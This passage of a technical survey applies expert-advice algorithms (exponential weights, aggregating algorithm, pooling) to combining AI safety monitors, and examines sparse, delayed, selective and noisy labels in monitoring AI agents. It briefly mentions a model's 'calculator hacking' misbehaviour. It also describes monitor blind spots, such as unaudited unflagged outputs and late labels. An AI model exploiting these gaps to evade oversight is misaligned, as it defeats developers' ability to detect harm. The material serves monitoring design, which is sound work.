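where "best" means the forecaster with the lowest total loss so far, chosen with hindsight. A stricter version uses the best fixed weighting of the forecasters as the benchmark. Low regret doesn't mean that the combined forecast is good, because if every forecaster is poor, matching the best of them achieves little. But most of the guarantees below hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has chosen.

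### Exponential weights

The standard method, *exponential weights*, works as follows.

1. Give each of the N forecasters a weight of 1/N.
2. Combine their forecasts for the next output, using the weights.
3. Observe the outcome and calculate each forecaster's loss.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(−η × loss), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The number η is the *learning rate*. With η = 0.1, if one forecaster's loss on an output is 1 higher than another's, its weight falls by about 10% relative to the other's. After any number of outputs, each weight is proportional to e^(−η × total loss), so the final weights don't depend on the order of the outcomes.

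### Log loss and Bayesian updating

Under log loss with η = 1, the factor e^(−loss) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Step 4 is then Bayes' theorem with the forecasters as rival hypotheses, and the combined forecast is the linear pool. The guarantee holds even if all the forecasters are wrong. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) points out that, unlike in ordinary Bayesian learning, the forecasters don't have to follow any particular strategy.

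The table shows the method applied to A, B and C, whose forecasts are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

| Outputs so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 5,000 harmless | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.004 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5,000 harmless, then 1 harmful | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 1 in 6,000 |

A assigned a probability of 95% to 5,000 harmless outputs in a row, B assigned 61% and C assigned 0.7%, so C loses nearly all its weight. The harmful output then multiplies C's weight relative to A's by 100, and C's weight rises to 0.09. If B has the true rate, its weight takes an average of about 7,000 outputs to reach 100 times C's and about 33,000 to reach 100 times A's.

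The proof that regret is at most ln N is short. Let Pᵢ be the product of the probabilities that forecaster i has given to the outcomes so far. Before rescaling, and starting from 1 instead of 1/N, this is the forecaster's weight. The combined forecast gives the next outcome the probability

(P₁p₁ + … + P_Np_N) / (P₁ + … + P_N)

where pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gives to that outcome. This is the new total weight divided by the old one. When we multiply these ratios over all the outputs, everything cancels except the last total and the first, which was N:

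product of the combined forecast's probabilities = (P₁ + … + P_N) / N

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the best forecaster. As *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains, a total log loss is minus the logarithm of such a product. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides therefore gives

total loss of the combined forecast ≤ total loss of the best forecaster + ln N

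For three forecasters, the bound ln N is 1.10, however long the method runs. In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs with 10 harmful ones, the total log loss would have been 14 higher using A than using B, and 67 higher using C. Using exponential weights, it would have been at most 1.10 higher than using B.

Even 1,000 forecasters raise the limit on regret only to 6.9. The developer can also give a forecaster it doubts a lower starting weight. According to *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice* (2023), the regret to that forecaster under log loss is then at most the logarithm of 1 divided by its starting weight, which is 4.6 for a starting weight of 1%. But a forecaster that gives zero probability to something that then occurs falls to a weight of zero and can never recover, so a minimum probability is still useful, although the guarantee holds without one.

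### Why other losses give larger regret

The constant limit on regret depends on the loss function. Suppose instead that each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0. One monitor always answers "harmful", another always answers "harmless", and a fair coin decides whether each output is harmful. Over T outputs, any method will make T/2 mistakes on average, but the better of the two monitors will make about 0.4√T fewer, or 40 fewer in 10,000 outputs. Nobody can know in advance which monitor will do better, so regret has to grow with √T.

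*Robust Online Learning* (2026) gives a matching upper limit, of order √(T ln N), for any losses between 0 and 1. It comes from a standard bound on the average regret of exponential weights:

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the extra loss from learning slowly, and the second is the extra loss from overreacting to luck. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √(T ln N/2). For three forecasters and 100,000 outputs, the bound is 234, compared with 1.10 under log loss.

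Log loss avoids this growth because it rewards hedging. Suppose one forecaster gives every output a 90% probability of harm, another gives 10%, and half the outputs turn out to be harmful. The two forecasters each lose 1.20 on average, while a forecast of 50% loses only 0.69. A combined forecast gains from hedging whenever the two have similar weights, and this gain makes up for the times it follows the wrong one. If the loss were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, all three forecasts would lose 0.5 on average, so hedging would gain nothing.

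The √T bound is pessimistic for rare harms. *Robust Online Learning* also gives a bound of order √(L ln N) + ln N, where L is the best forecaster's total loss, which can be small even over a long run. However, the forecaster that makes the fewest mistakes may not be the one the developer wants. If 10 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything makes 10 mistakes, while one that recognises 98% of harmful outputs and 97% of harmless ones makes about 3,000. Exponential weights would quickly settle on the monitor that never flags anything, so regret would be very low but the harmful outputs would go undetected.

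A method that follows one forecaster at a time also has to choose at random. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) explains that any fixed rule can make twice as many mistakes as the best forecaster. If two forecasters always disagree, an opponent who knows the rule can make its choice wrong every time, while the better forecaster is wrong at most half the time.

### Vovk's aggregating algorithm

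The *aggregating algorithm*, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk introduced in 1990, extends Bayesian updating to other losses. It updates the weights in the same way but may combine the forecasts differently. For each possible outcome y, it calculates

g(y) = −(1/η) ln(w₁e^(−η × loss₁(y)) + … + w_Ne^(−η × loss_N(y)))

where lossᵢ(y) is what forecaster i would lose if y happened. It then looks for a forecast that loses no more than g(y) whichever outcome occurs. A loss is *mixable* if some η guarantees such a forecast for any weights and any set of forecasts. The ln N proof then works as before, with a limit of (ln N)/η. For log loss with η = 1, the forecast is the linear pool.

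The Brier score is also mixable, with η as high as 2, so its limit is half of ln N. For a yes-or-no event, the combined forecast can be

1/2 − (1/(2η))(g₀ − g₁)

where g₀ is the logarithm of the weighted sum in the formula for g(y) if the output is harmless, and g₁ is the same if it is harmful. With forecasts of 0.1% and 50% and equal weights, this gives about 31%, not the 25% of the linear pool. The linear pool also has constant regret under the Brier score, but V'yugin and Trunov's condition for it requires η to be at most 1/2, which raises the limit to 2 ln N.

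Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, note that no method can guarantee a regret bound of (ln N)/η if the loss isn't mixable at that η. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) cites a more general result by Vovk that only mixable losses allow any constant bound on regret.

*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) tested the algorithm on probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. The algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker at each point, although in football the best one kept changing and one was clearly worse than the rest. The theoretical limit on how far the algorithm's loss could exceed the best bookmaker's was fairly tight for tennis. The graphs looked the same when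 the algorithm waited for all simultaneous matches to finish before updating, which suggests that short delays in labelling have little effect on performance.

Sports results are much easier to learn from than rare harms. After 100,000 outputs with 10 harmful ones, log loss would give B nearly all the weight. The Brier score with η = 2 would give A, B and C weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and their linear pool would still be 3.4 in 10,000, more than three times the true rate. The regret guarantee would hold but be of little use, because its limit of 0.55 is much larger than the 0.08 by which B's total Brier score is lower than C's.

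Chernov and Vovk describe a method, *defensive forecasting*, that performs well under log loss and the Brier score at once. Its regret against any of the N forecasters is at most ln(2N) under log loss and half of that under the Brier score, or 1.79 and 0.90 for three forecasters. The method tracks the average of e^(η × regret) over all pairs of a forecaster and a score. This average starts at 1, and the method always picks a forecast that keeps it from rising. Since there are 2N pairs, no single pair's value can exceed 2N, which gives the two regret limits.

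### Matching the best mixture

A method can match the best forecaster and still do much worse than a simple average of the forecasters. Suppose one monitor is good at detecting violence and another at detecting hacking. Each assigns a 50% probability of harm to harmful outputs of the kind it detects well and 0.1% to those of the other kind, and they agree on harmless outputs. Over 10 harmful outputs of each kind, each monitor has a total log loss of 76.0. Exponential weighting also has a loss of 76.0, so its regret is zero. But a fixed, equal average of the two monitors would assign about 25% to every harmful output, for a loss of only 27.7.

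Bayesian updating does so badly because it assumes that one of the monitors is right about everything. After a violent output, it gives most of the weight to the violence monitor, so the combined forecast gives the next hacking output a low probability.

The developer can fix this by treating each possible weighting as a forecaster. With two monitors, the developer can set up 101 linear pools, giving the violence monitor a weight of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and apply Bayesian updating to the pools. By the ln N proof, the total loss is at most ln 101, or 4.6, above that of the best pool. In the example, the total loss is at most 32.3 instead of 76.0.

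Thomas Cover's "universal portfolio" of 1991 applies the same idea to investments, using every possible mixture instead of 101 of them. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a later result by Vovk and Chris Watkins that regret to the best linear pool of forecasters needs to grow only with the logarithm of T. The main difficulty is computing time, since ten forecasters with weights in steps of 10% already have 92,378 possible weightings. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) proposes a more efficient method for log loss, with a regret bound that doesn't depend on how large any single loss is.

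The aggregating algorithm can also compete with more complicated rules. *Linear Probability Forecasting* (Zhdanov and Kalnishkan, 2010) uses it to match the best linear function of an input's features under the Brier score. A monitoring team could use such a function to make the forecast depend on, say, the length of a conversation.

### Learning a logarithmic pool

Learning weights for the logarithmic pool is harder. For losses that have a maximum, Neyman and Roughgarden show that a simple method can learn the weights of the matching pool with regret of order √T. At each step, the method moves the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. But log loss has no maximum, and one extreme forecast can ruin a logarithmic pool, as in the earlier example with a forecast of e^(−100).

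Neyman and Roughgarden show that this rules out any guarantee if forecasts and outcomes can be arbitrary. The method must choose its weights before seeing the forecasts, so with two forecasters, an opponent can make the one with more weight give the extreme forecast. If that forecast is e^(−T), the pool loses about T/2 or more in one step, and it can never catch up if the other forecaster is perfect from then on.

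They therefore assume that forecasters are calibrated. For a yes-or-no event, a calibrated forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of q or less in at most a fraction 2q of cases. This lets them limit the damage from extreme forecasts.

Their algorithm starts with equal weights. After each outcome, it calculates for every forecaster

slope = the forecaster's log loss − the log loss the pool expected that forecaster to have

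The second term is the average of the forecaster's possible losses, using the pool's own probabilities. The slope shows how the pool's loss would change with more weight on that forecaster. The algorithm then changes each weight according to

1/(new weight)^(1−α) = 1/(old weight)^(1−α) + η × slope + c

where α is any number between 0 and 1/2, and c is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. A forecaster that did worse than the pool expected, relative to the others, loses weight.

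When A, B and C have equal weights, the pool's forecast is 1 in 10,000. Each harmless output moves the weights slightly towards A, and each harmful one moves them about 10,000 times as far towards C. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, these movements cancel on average.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the expected regret to the best fixed logarithmic pool is of order √T log T. The difficult part of the proof is that an informed forecaster with a small weight can cause a large loss. Each such loss also raises the forecaster's weight, so these losses can't happen too often. They also show that no algorithm of this type with a constant step size can do better than order √T.

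This result mainly concerns very long runs. With three forecasters and 100,000 outputs, the explicit bound in the proof is more than seven million, while A's total loss is 116. The prescribed η is also so small, about six in a million, that ten harmful outputs would change the weights by less than 0.0001. A larger η may work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

AI monitors may also fail the calibration assumption, as Llama-Guard 4 seems to. Neyman and Roughgarden cite evidence that modern neural networks are calibrated when trained with a proper scoring rule, but a safety monitor often works on traffic unlike its training data. The proof also requires calibration at every step, not just on average over a month. It allows forecasters to understate the probability of an outcome by some constant factor, such as 10, but no constant factor is large enough if a monitor assigns zero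 probability of harm to a new kind of harmful output.

A developer who only wants a low log loss can avoid the assumption by treating 101 logarithmic pools with different fixed weights as forecasters and combining them by Bayesian updating, as with the linear pools above. The total log loss would be at most 4.6 higher than that of the best pool, even if the original monitors were badly miscalibrated. The result would be a linear mixture of logarithmic pools, so this doesn't solve Neyman and Roughgarden's problem, which requires a single logarithmic pool.

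The table compares the three aims under log loss.

| Benchmark | Method | How regret grows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecaster | Bayesian updating over forecasters | At most ln N | No assumption about forecasters |
| Best linear pool | Bayesian updating over all weightings | With log T | Much computing time if there are many forecasters |
| Best logarithmic pool | Neyman and Roughgarden's algorithm | With √T log T | Forecasters calibrated at every step |

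### Forecasters that cover only some cases

Some monitors cover only part of the traffic, such as code or English text. The developer then has to decide how to update the weight of a monitor that gives no forecast. Assigning it zero loss would be a mistake, because every monitor that does give a forecast incurs some loss, so the one that gave none would gain weight relative to the others.

For example, suppose three monitors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third evaluates only code. On a chat reply, the first gives a 1% probability of harm and the second gives 10%. If the reply is harmful and the third monitor is assigned zero loss, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.85, although it made no forecast.

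The solution is to treat a forecaster that gives no forecast as if it had given the combined forecast. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick". Under log loss, the forecaster's weight then stays the same. In the example, the linear pool of the first two monitors, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1, is 4.4%. After the harmful reply, their weights become 0.11 and 0.69, and the code monitor's weight stays at 0.2.

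Chernov and Vovk prove that the usual limit then applies to each forecaster on the cases it covers. Under log loss, the combined forecast loses at most ln N more than the code monitor on code, and at most ln N more than the English monitor on English. The limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which cases each monitor will cover, but it does not apply to cases that no monitor covers.

V'yugin and Trunov extend this to forecasters that state a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence differs from the forecast probability, since a monitor can be fully confident that the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. The method multiplies each forecaster's weight by its confidence when pooling. It then scores the forecaster on a mixture of its own loss and the combined forecast's loss, so a forecaster with confidence 0.7 gets 70% of its own loss and 30% of the combined forecast's. The regret at each step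 is also weighted by confidence, and its total is at most (ln N)/η for any mixable loss.

They applied the method to electricity demand, with forecasters that specialised in particular seasons and times of day. Each forecaster's confidence was full within its own period and fell gradually to zero outside it. A monitor trained on English could similarly have partial confidence on conversations that mix languages.

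### AEGIS, an early test on safety classifiers

At NVIDIA, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) applied exponential weights to AI safety in *AEGIS*. They fine-tuned three classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts and replies, two based on Meta's Llama Guard and one on NVIDIA's NeMo 43B model. Their training data included an ambiguous category, "Needs Caution", which the "defensive" classifiers treated as unsafe and the "permissive" one treated as safe.

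The best classifier depended on the data. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe content that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Classifier | OpenAI moderation data | ToxicChat | NVIDIA's own test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| NeMo 43B, defensive | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

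This is a good reason to learn the weights during use. In AEGIS, each classifier answers 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The algorithm picks one classifier at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its answer. Once the label is available, it multiplies each classifier's weight by e^(−η × loss), with η = 0.05. If each mistake has a loss of 1, a classifier has to make about 92 more mistakes than another before its weight falls to a hundredth of the other's.

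Ghosh and colleagues ran the algorithm on the 1,680 prompts in the OpenAI moderation data, one at a time, using labels from GPT-4. The graphs show its performance approaching that of the best classifier, as the theory predicts. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound given earlier allows, on average, up to about 32 more mistakes than the best classifier makes, or 2% of the prompts. They also tried adding random perturbations to the weights, because the plain version can be slow to switch, and they suggest alternating periods with and without labels.

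The experiment shows that the weights can be used to identify the classifier that agrees most with GPT-4, which may not be the most accurate one. On a separate set of 100 test prompts about severe harms, GPT-4 scored 89%, while the three classifiers scored between 97% and 100%. If GPT-4 made similar mistakes on the moderation data, the algorithm sometimes penalised classifiers for correct answers.

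The experiment also doesn't test pooling, because AEGIS uses only one classifier's answer at a time. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last classifier flags a harmful prompt. AEGIS lets the prompt through 90% of the time. A linear pool would give the prompt a score of 0.1, which the developer could compare with a threshold. The pool also has a better expected Brier score than a random choice, as explained earlier. If classifiers with 70% of the weight flag a harmful prompt, the expected score is 0.30 for the random choice and 0.09 for the pool.

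### Weighted voting among language models

Later work has tried to find the best group of models instead of the best single one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) points out that a group can be more accurate than any of its members. For example, if three models are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 82.6% of the time. If the best model is instead right 90% of the time and the other two are unchanged, the vote is right only 86.8% of the time, so following that model alone is better.

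For independent votes on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for each model is the log odds of its accuracy. If the best of three models is 80% accurate, its weight is 1.39, and the other two can outvote it with a combined weight of 1.69. If it is 90% accurate, its weight is 2.20 and they can't. No such simple formula exists for questions with more than two answers, so Liu and Etesami's method searches for the best weights. It estimates a range for each model's accuracy, uses the top of that range, and recalculates the weights after each answer. Using the top of the range ensures that a model with little track record can still influence the result.

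They tested this on question answering, with up to 10,000 questions per run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weighted voting among nine models reached 92.7% accuracy, which they calculated was the highest possible for that group, compared with 60.4% for a general-purpose learning algorithm. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, weighted voting among five models reached 73.5%, compared with 69.4% for the learning algorithm. A second method, which drops weak models and gives the rest equal votes, reached 81.0% on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, compared with 66.4% for another standard algorithm.

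The table of main results doesn't include the best single model, so it can't show how much the voting contributed. The calculation of a committee's accuracy also assumes independent errors. Liu and Etesami say their guarantees hold when errors are correlated because the methods use only each model's own accuracy. But those accuracies can't show whether two models make the same mistakes, and Kohli's nine models were equivalent to only about two independent ones. A committee that looks best when errors are assumed to be independent may therefore do worse than its best member.

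Other recent work applies similar updates to tasks where checking an answer is easier. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026) has several models write a database query, chooses the query with the most weight behind it, and reduces the weight of every model that was wrong. If no correct answer is available, it checks only whether the query runs, so a wrong query can pass.

The task in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) is closer to safety monitoring, because the models rate the quality of other models' replies. The method learns how much weight to give a newly trained rating model and how much to give an ensemble that also includes the larger model that taught it. It estimates losses from sampled feedback, and its regret bound grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. For T = 100,000 replies, these are about 2,150 and 316, before any constants.

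## When few outcomes are checked

The guarantees for learned weights assume that a grader labels every output immediately and without error. A developer with ten million outputs a day can't label nearly that many. Harmful outputs are rare, graders have time for only a small sample, a monitor often decides which outputs they see, some labels arrive weeks late, and some are wrong. These problems need different remedies, and collecting more labels of the same kind helps with only some of them.

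### Rare harms

Suppose a system produces 2 harmful outputs per 100,000, while a forecaster says 1 per 100,000. A grader checks randomly chosen outputs until the evidence favours the true rate by 20 to 1. Each harmful output is twice as likely under the true rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the logarithm of the odds between the two rates. Each harmless output subtracts about 0.00001. If p is the true rate and q is the forecast, the average gain per output is about

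p ln(p/q) − (p − q) = 0.00002 × 0.693 − 0.00001 = 0.00000386

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3, so the grader needs to check about 780,000 outputs, of which about 16 will be harmful. Even then, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is about half, because 15 harmful outputs would give odds of 13 to 1. At one minute per output, checking them would take 13,000 hours, more than six years for one full-time reviewer.

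The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of rates.

| True rate | Rival forecast | Outputs to check | Harmful outputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (B) | 1 in 1,000 (C) | 4,500 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (B) | 1 in 100,000 (A) | 21,000 | 2 |
| 2 per 100,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 780,000 | 16 |
| 2 per 100,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 | 4 million | 80 |
| 2 per million | 1 per million | 7.8 million | 16 |

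A long run of harmless outputs is enough to reject a forecast that is ten times too high. Telling apart two forecasts that differ by a factor of two takes about 16 harmful outputs, however rare the harm is. If the harm is half as common, finding those 16 means checking about twice as many outputs.

If a grader checks n random outputs and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful outputs, p, could be as high as about 3/n. The chance of finding none is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. If all of 10,000 checked outputs are harmless, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that produces ten million outputs a day would produce 3,000 harmful ones.

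For OpenAI's sample of 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, this rule would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. The limit mentioned earlier for new kinds of misbehaviour, 1 in 35,000 or about 2.9 per 100,000, is higher partly because it requires a behaviour to appear at least ten times. Williams and colleagues also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that exceeded the limit, which leaves 0.5% for each. The chance of a behaviour appearing fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when it is common enough to appear 20 times on average, or 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. If the search recognised only half of the cases, the limit would double.

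Random checking is a poor way to study very rare harms. Before release, importance sampling of model outputs can help. After release, graders can concentrate on suspicious outputs, provided they record how they chose them.

### Learning from a random sample

*Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) examines how well a method can learn when it can request only m labels over T outputs. The paper's solution is a small change to exponential weights.

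1. For each output, toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability ε = m/T.
2. On tails, leave the weights alone.
3. On heads, request the label, divide each forecaster's loss by ε, and update the weights as usual.

Dividing the loss by ε makes up for the missing labels. If 1 output in 100 gets a label, a loss of 1 counts as 100 when the output is labelled and as zero otherwise, which averages to 1. The learning rate has to be small so that these large losses don't change the weights too much at once. With three forecasters and 1,000 labels, each labelled mistake lowers a forecaster's weight by about 5% at the prescribed rate.

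Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) proves that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

T√(2 ln N/m)

For three forecasters, 100,000 outputs and 1,000 labels, this formula gives about 4,700, ten times what it gives when every output is labelled. The regret per output depends on the number of labels, not the amount of traffic, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer rather than the size of the country.

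No other method can do much better in the worst case. With two forecasters and a loss of 1 per mistake, any method will, on some sequence of outcomes, lose at least 0.14T/√m more than the better forecaster, or about 440 here. The upper limit applies only to the average over the coin tosses. For a single run, the textbook's limit that holds with 95% probability is about 51,000, more than half of the largest possible loss.

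Log loss has no maximum, so these limits don't cover it, but a simpler method works. The developer can ignore unlabelled outputs and apply Bayes' theorem to the labelled ones. On those, the combined forecast's total log loss is at most ln N more than the best forecaster's. Since the coin flips that determine which outputs are labelled don't depend on the forecasts or outcomes, the expected regret over all outputs is at most (T/m) ln N, or 110 in this example.

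This is still too loose to help choose between A, B and C, since even C's total loss is only 67 higher than B's. If B is right, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random labels include no harmful output. If they include none, A, B and C would have weights of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, so the labels would count somewhat against C but hardly separate A from B.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) presents a method that can reduce the number of labels needed by requesting them mostly when the forecasters' weighted votes are split. If one forecaster is clearly the best, the method needs roughly √T labels for T outputs, or about 320 for 100,000. In simulations with 225 forecasters and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than when it used every label. For safety monitoring, though, skipping checks when monitors agree is risky, because monitors that share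 an error will all classify the same harmful output as harmless.

Review is more useful before a decision than after it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) considers a learner that can sometimes request the best action in advance. With 10,000 such requests over 100,000 outputs and three forecasters, the limit on regret is about 220, compared with about 1,500 for the same number of ordinary labels. A developer could get a similar benefit by holding some outputs for review before release.

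### When the monitor chooses what gets checked

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies use monitors to flag suspicious activity by their internal agents, and human reviewers examine what the monitors flag. At many companies, the outputs checked are therefore not a random sample. Reviewers can learn how many flags are false alarms, but not how much harm the monitors miss. A monitor that misses 90% of harmful sessions can have the same proportion of false alarms among its flags as one that misses none.

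If a system blocks an agent's action, nobody sees whether the action would have done damage, so a mistaken block may go unnoticed. A grader can still read a blocked reply and judge its content, but it is harder to judge the effect of an action that never happened.

Selective review also distorts learned weights. Suppose a second monitor detects a kind of harm that the first one misses. If reviewers check only the first monitor's flags, the second gets no credit for these detections.

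Researchers call this problem *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to an imagined packing plant where a worker learns to recognise bad apples by sight but can check a judgement only by tasting the apple. In monitoring, reviewing a case corresponds to tasting an apple. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), which lets the learner choose the order of the cases, records a star instead of a label whenever the learner predicts 0.

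Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give an example of how much this can matter. Suppose that exactly one prompt leads to harm, and nobody knows in advance which one. If every prompt is labelled, a learner needs only one mistake to identify it. If only flagged prompts are labelled, the learner has to flag the harmful prompt to find it, and the expected number of mistakes can grow with √T. If instead all but one of the prompts were harmful, one mistake would be enough even if only flagged prompts were labelled.

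They also quote an older result by Helmbold and colleagues. If a learner with full labels makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, a randomised version with selective labels makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T M₋)

mistakes on average. The second term is the price of random audits. Suppose reviewers check each unflagged output with probability a. This costs about aT checks, nearly all of harmless outputs. The learner improves only when a check happens to find a missed harm, which takes 1/a misses on average, and it needs at most M₋ such corrections. The total, aT + M₋/a, is smallest when a = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T M₋).

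If an unnecessary check and a missed harm are equally bad, the best audit rate for 100,000 outputs with M₋ = 10 is 1%, which means about 1,000 checks and up to 1,000 missed harms. If a missed harm is 100 times worse, the best rate is 10%, which means 10,000 checks and at most about 100 missed harms.

Helmbold's bound assumes that at least one of the learner's rules is always right. Raman and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that regret still grows only slightly faster than √T, close to the rate with full labels. These are worst-case theorems, not measurements on AI monitors, but they give a good reason to audit some unflagged outputs at random.

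### Reweighting the audited labels

An audit is useful only if the developer accounts for each output's chance of being checked. For example, a monitor might flag 10,000 of a million outputs, and reviewers might check all of these and a random 1% of the rest.

| Group | Outputs | Checked | Found harmful | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
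| Unflagged | 990,000 | 9,900 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

An unflagged output had a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, so each harmful one found counts as 100. The estimated total is 280 harmful outputs, or 28 per 100,000. Counting only the flagged harmful outputs would give 8 per 100,000. Dividing the 82 harmful outputs found by the 19,900 checked would give 412 per 100,000, because flagged outputs make up half of the checks but only 1% of the traffic.

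The estimate is still rough because it depends heavily on the two harmful outputs the audit found. The 95% range for the number missed is about 24 to 720, so the monitor may have caught from 10% to 77% of harmful outputs. Even if the audit had found none, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 300 missed harmful outputs.

For the same number of checks, reviewers get a better estimate if they concentrate on outputs with higher scores, but only up to a point. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed harms are among 90,000 outputs with medium scores, and the other 50 are among 900,000 with low scores. All three plans below use 9,900 checks.

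| Share of medium scores checked | Share of low scores checked | Typical error in the number of missed harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 141 |
| 4% | 0.7% | 103 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 226 |

The last plan usually finds none of the 50 low-scoring harms, and when it finds one, it counts that one as 1,000. A plan that never checked low scores would look more stable but would always miss those 50. Every output therefore needs some chance of an audit, and that chance shouldn't be extremely small.

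The same reweighting works for learning. If a forecaster has a loss of 2 on an output that had a 1% chance of being checked, the loss counts as 200. The developer has to record these probabilities when drawing the sample, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Late labels

Some harms take time to appear. A fault in code written by an AI agent may cause no harm until someone uses the program weeks later.

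*Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2018) studies labels that always arrive D outputs late. The theoretically optimal approach is to run D copies of the learning algorithm and use them in turn, so that each copy receives its last label before it forecasts again. Under log loss with N forecasters, each copy has a regret of at most ln N, so the total regret is at most D ln N. For three forecasters and a delay of 1,000 outputs, this bound is about 1,100, compared with 1.10 without a delay.

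Each copy learns from only one in every D labels, which is wasteful in practice, so Korotin and colleagues also propose a version with one set of weights that learns from all the labels. Its regret grows with √T.

Delays in AI monitoring can be much longer than 1,000 outputs. The GPT-5.4 outcomes came from traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026, and Williams and colleagues first looked at them on 21 April, 26 to 40 days later. A system that produces ten million outputs a day, with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, would produce 26,000 harmful outputs in 26 days.

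A new kind of misbehaviour may go unlabelled for even longer, because graders can't label it until someone has defined it. Calculator hacking, for example, appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when OpenAI wasn't yet tracking it.

Counting an output as harmless because nobody has reported a problem yet makes recent traffic look too safe. If 60% of the harms reported in past cases were reported within a month, and last month's traffic has 6 reported harms, the best estimate is that 10 will eventually be reported. This correction works only if harms are still reported at the same speed, and it doesn't account for harms that nobody ever reports.

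### Graders that make mistakes

Even a very accurate grader can be useless for measuring a rare harm. Suppose 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, and a grader marks all of these as harmful, along with 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs. In a million outputs, it marks 10 correctly and about 100 by mistake. The observed rate is then about 11 per 100,000 instead of 1, and about ten of every eleven outputs marked harmful are harmless.

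Learning from these labels will favour the wrong forecaster. A's forecast of 1 in 100,000 is exactly right, but B's forecast of 1 in 10,000 is closer to the rate the grader reports. After about 18,000 labels, the evidence will on average favour B by 20 to 1, and more labels will make the error worse.

The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of harmful outputs that the grader marks as harmful, and f the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmful. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, the observed rate is

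p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

In the example, this is (0.00011 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.0001), or 1 in 100,000, which is the correct rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes a grader better than random guessing, so s must exceed f.

The correction works well for common outcomes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes an AI judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge would score a model with 50% accuracy at 60%, and one with 60% accuracy at 66%. The correction recovers the true figures if the judge's error rates are known.

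For rare harms, the developer can't know the error rates precisely enough to estimate the true rate. If the false positive rate in the example were 1.1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true rate would be zero. To estimate the true rate to within about 50%, the developer would have to measure the false positive rate on about 16 million outputs known to be harmless, and a developer with that many reliable labels wouldn't need the grader.

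*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how small these calibration sets can be. It used GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of comments and measure how often reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the correction gives zero whenever the observed match rate is below 3.2%. With so few pairs, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 9%.

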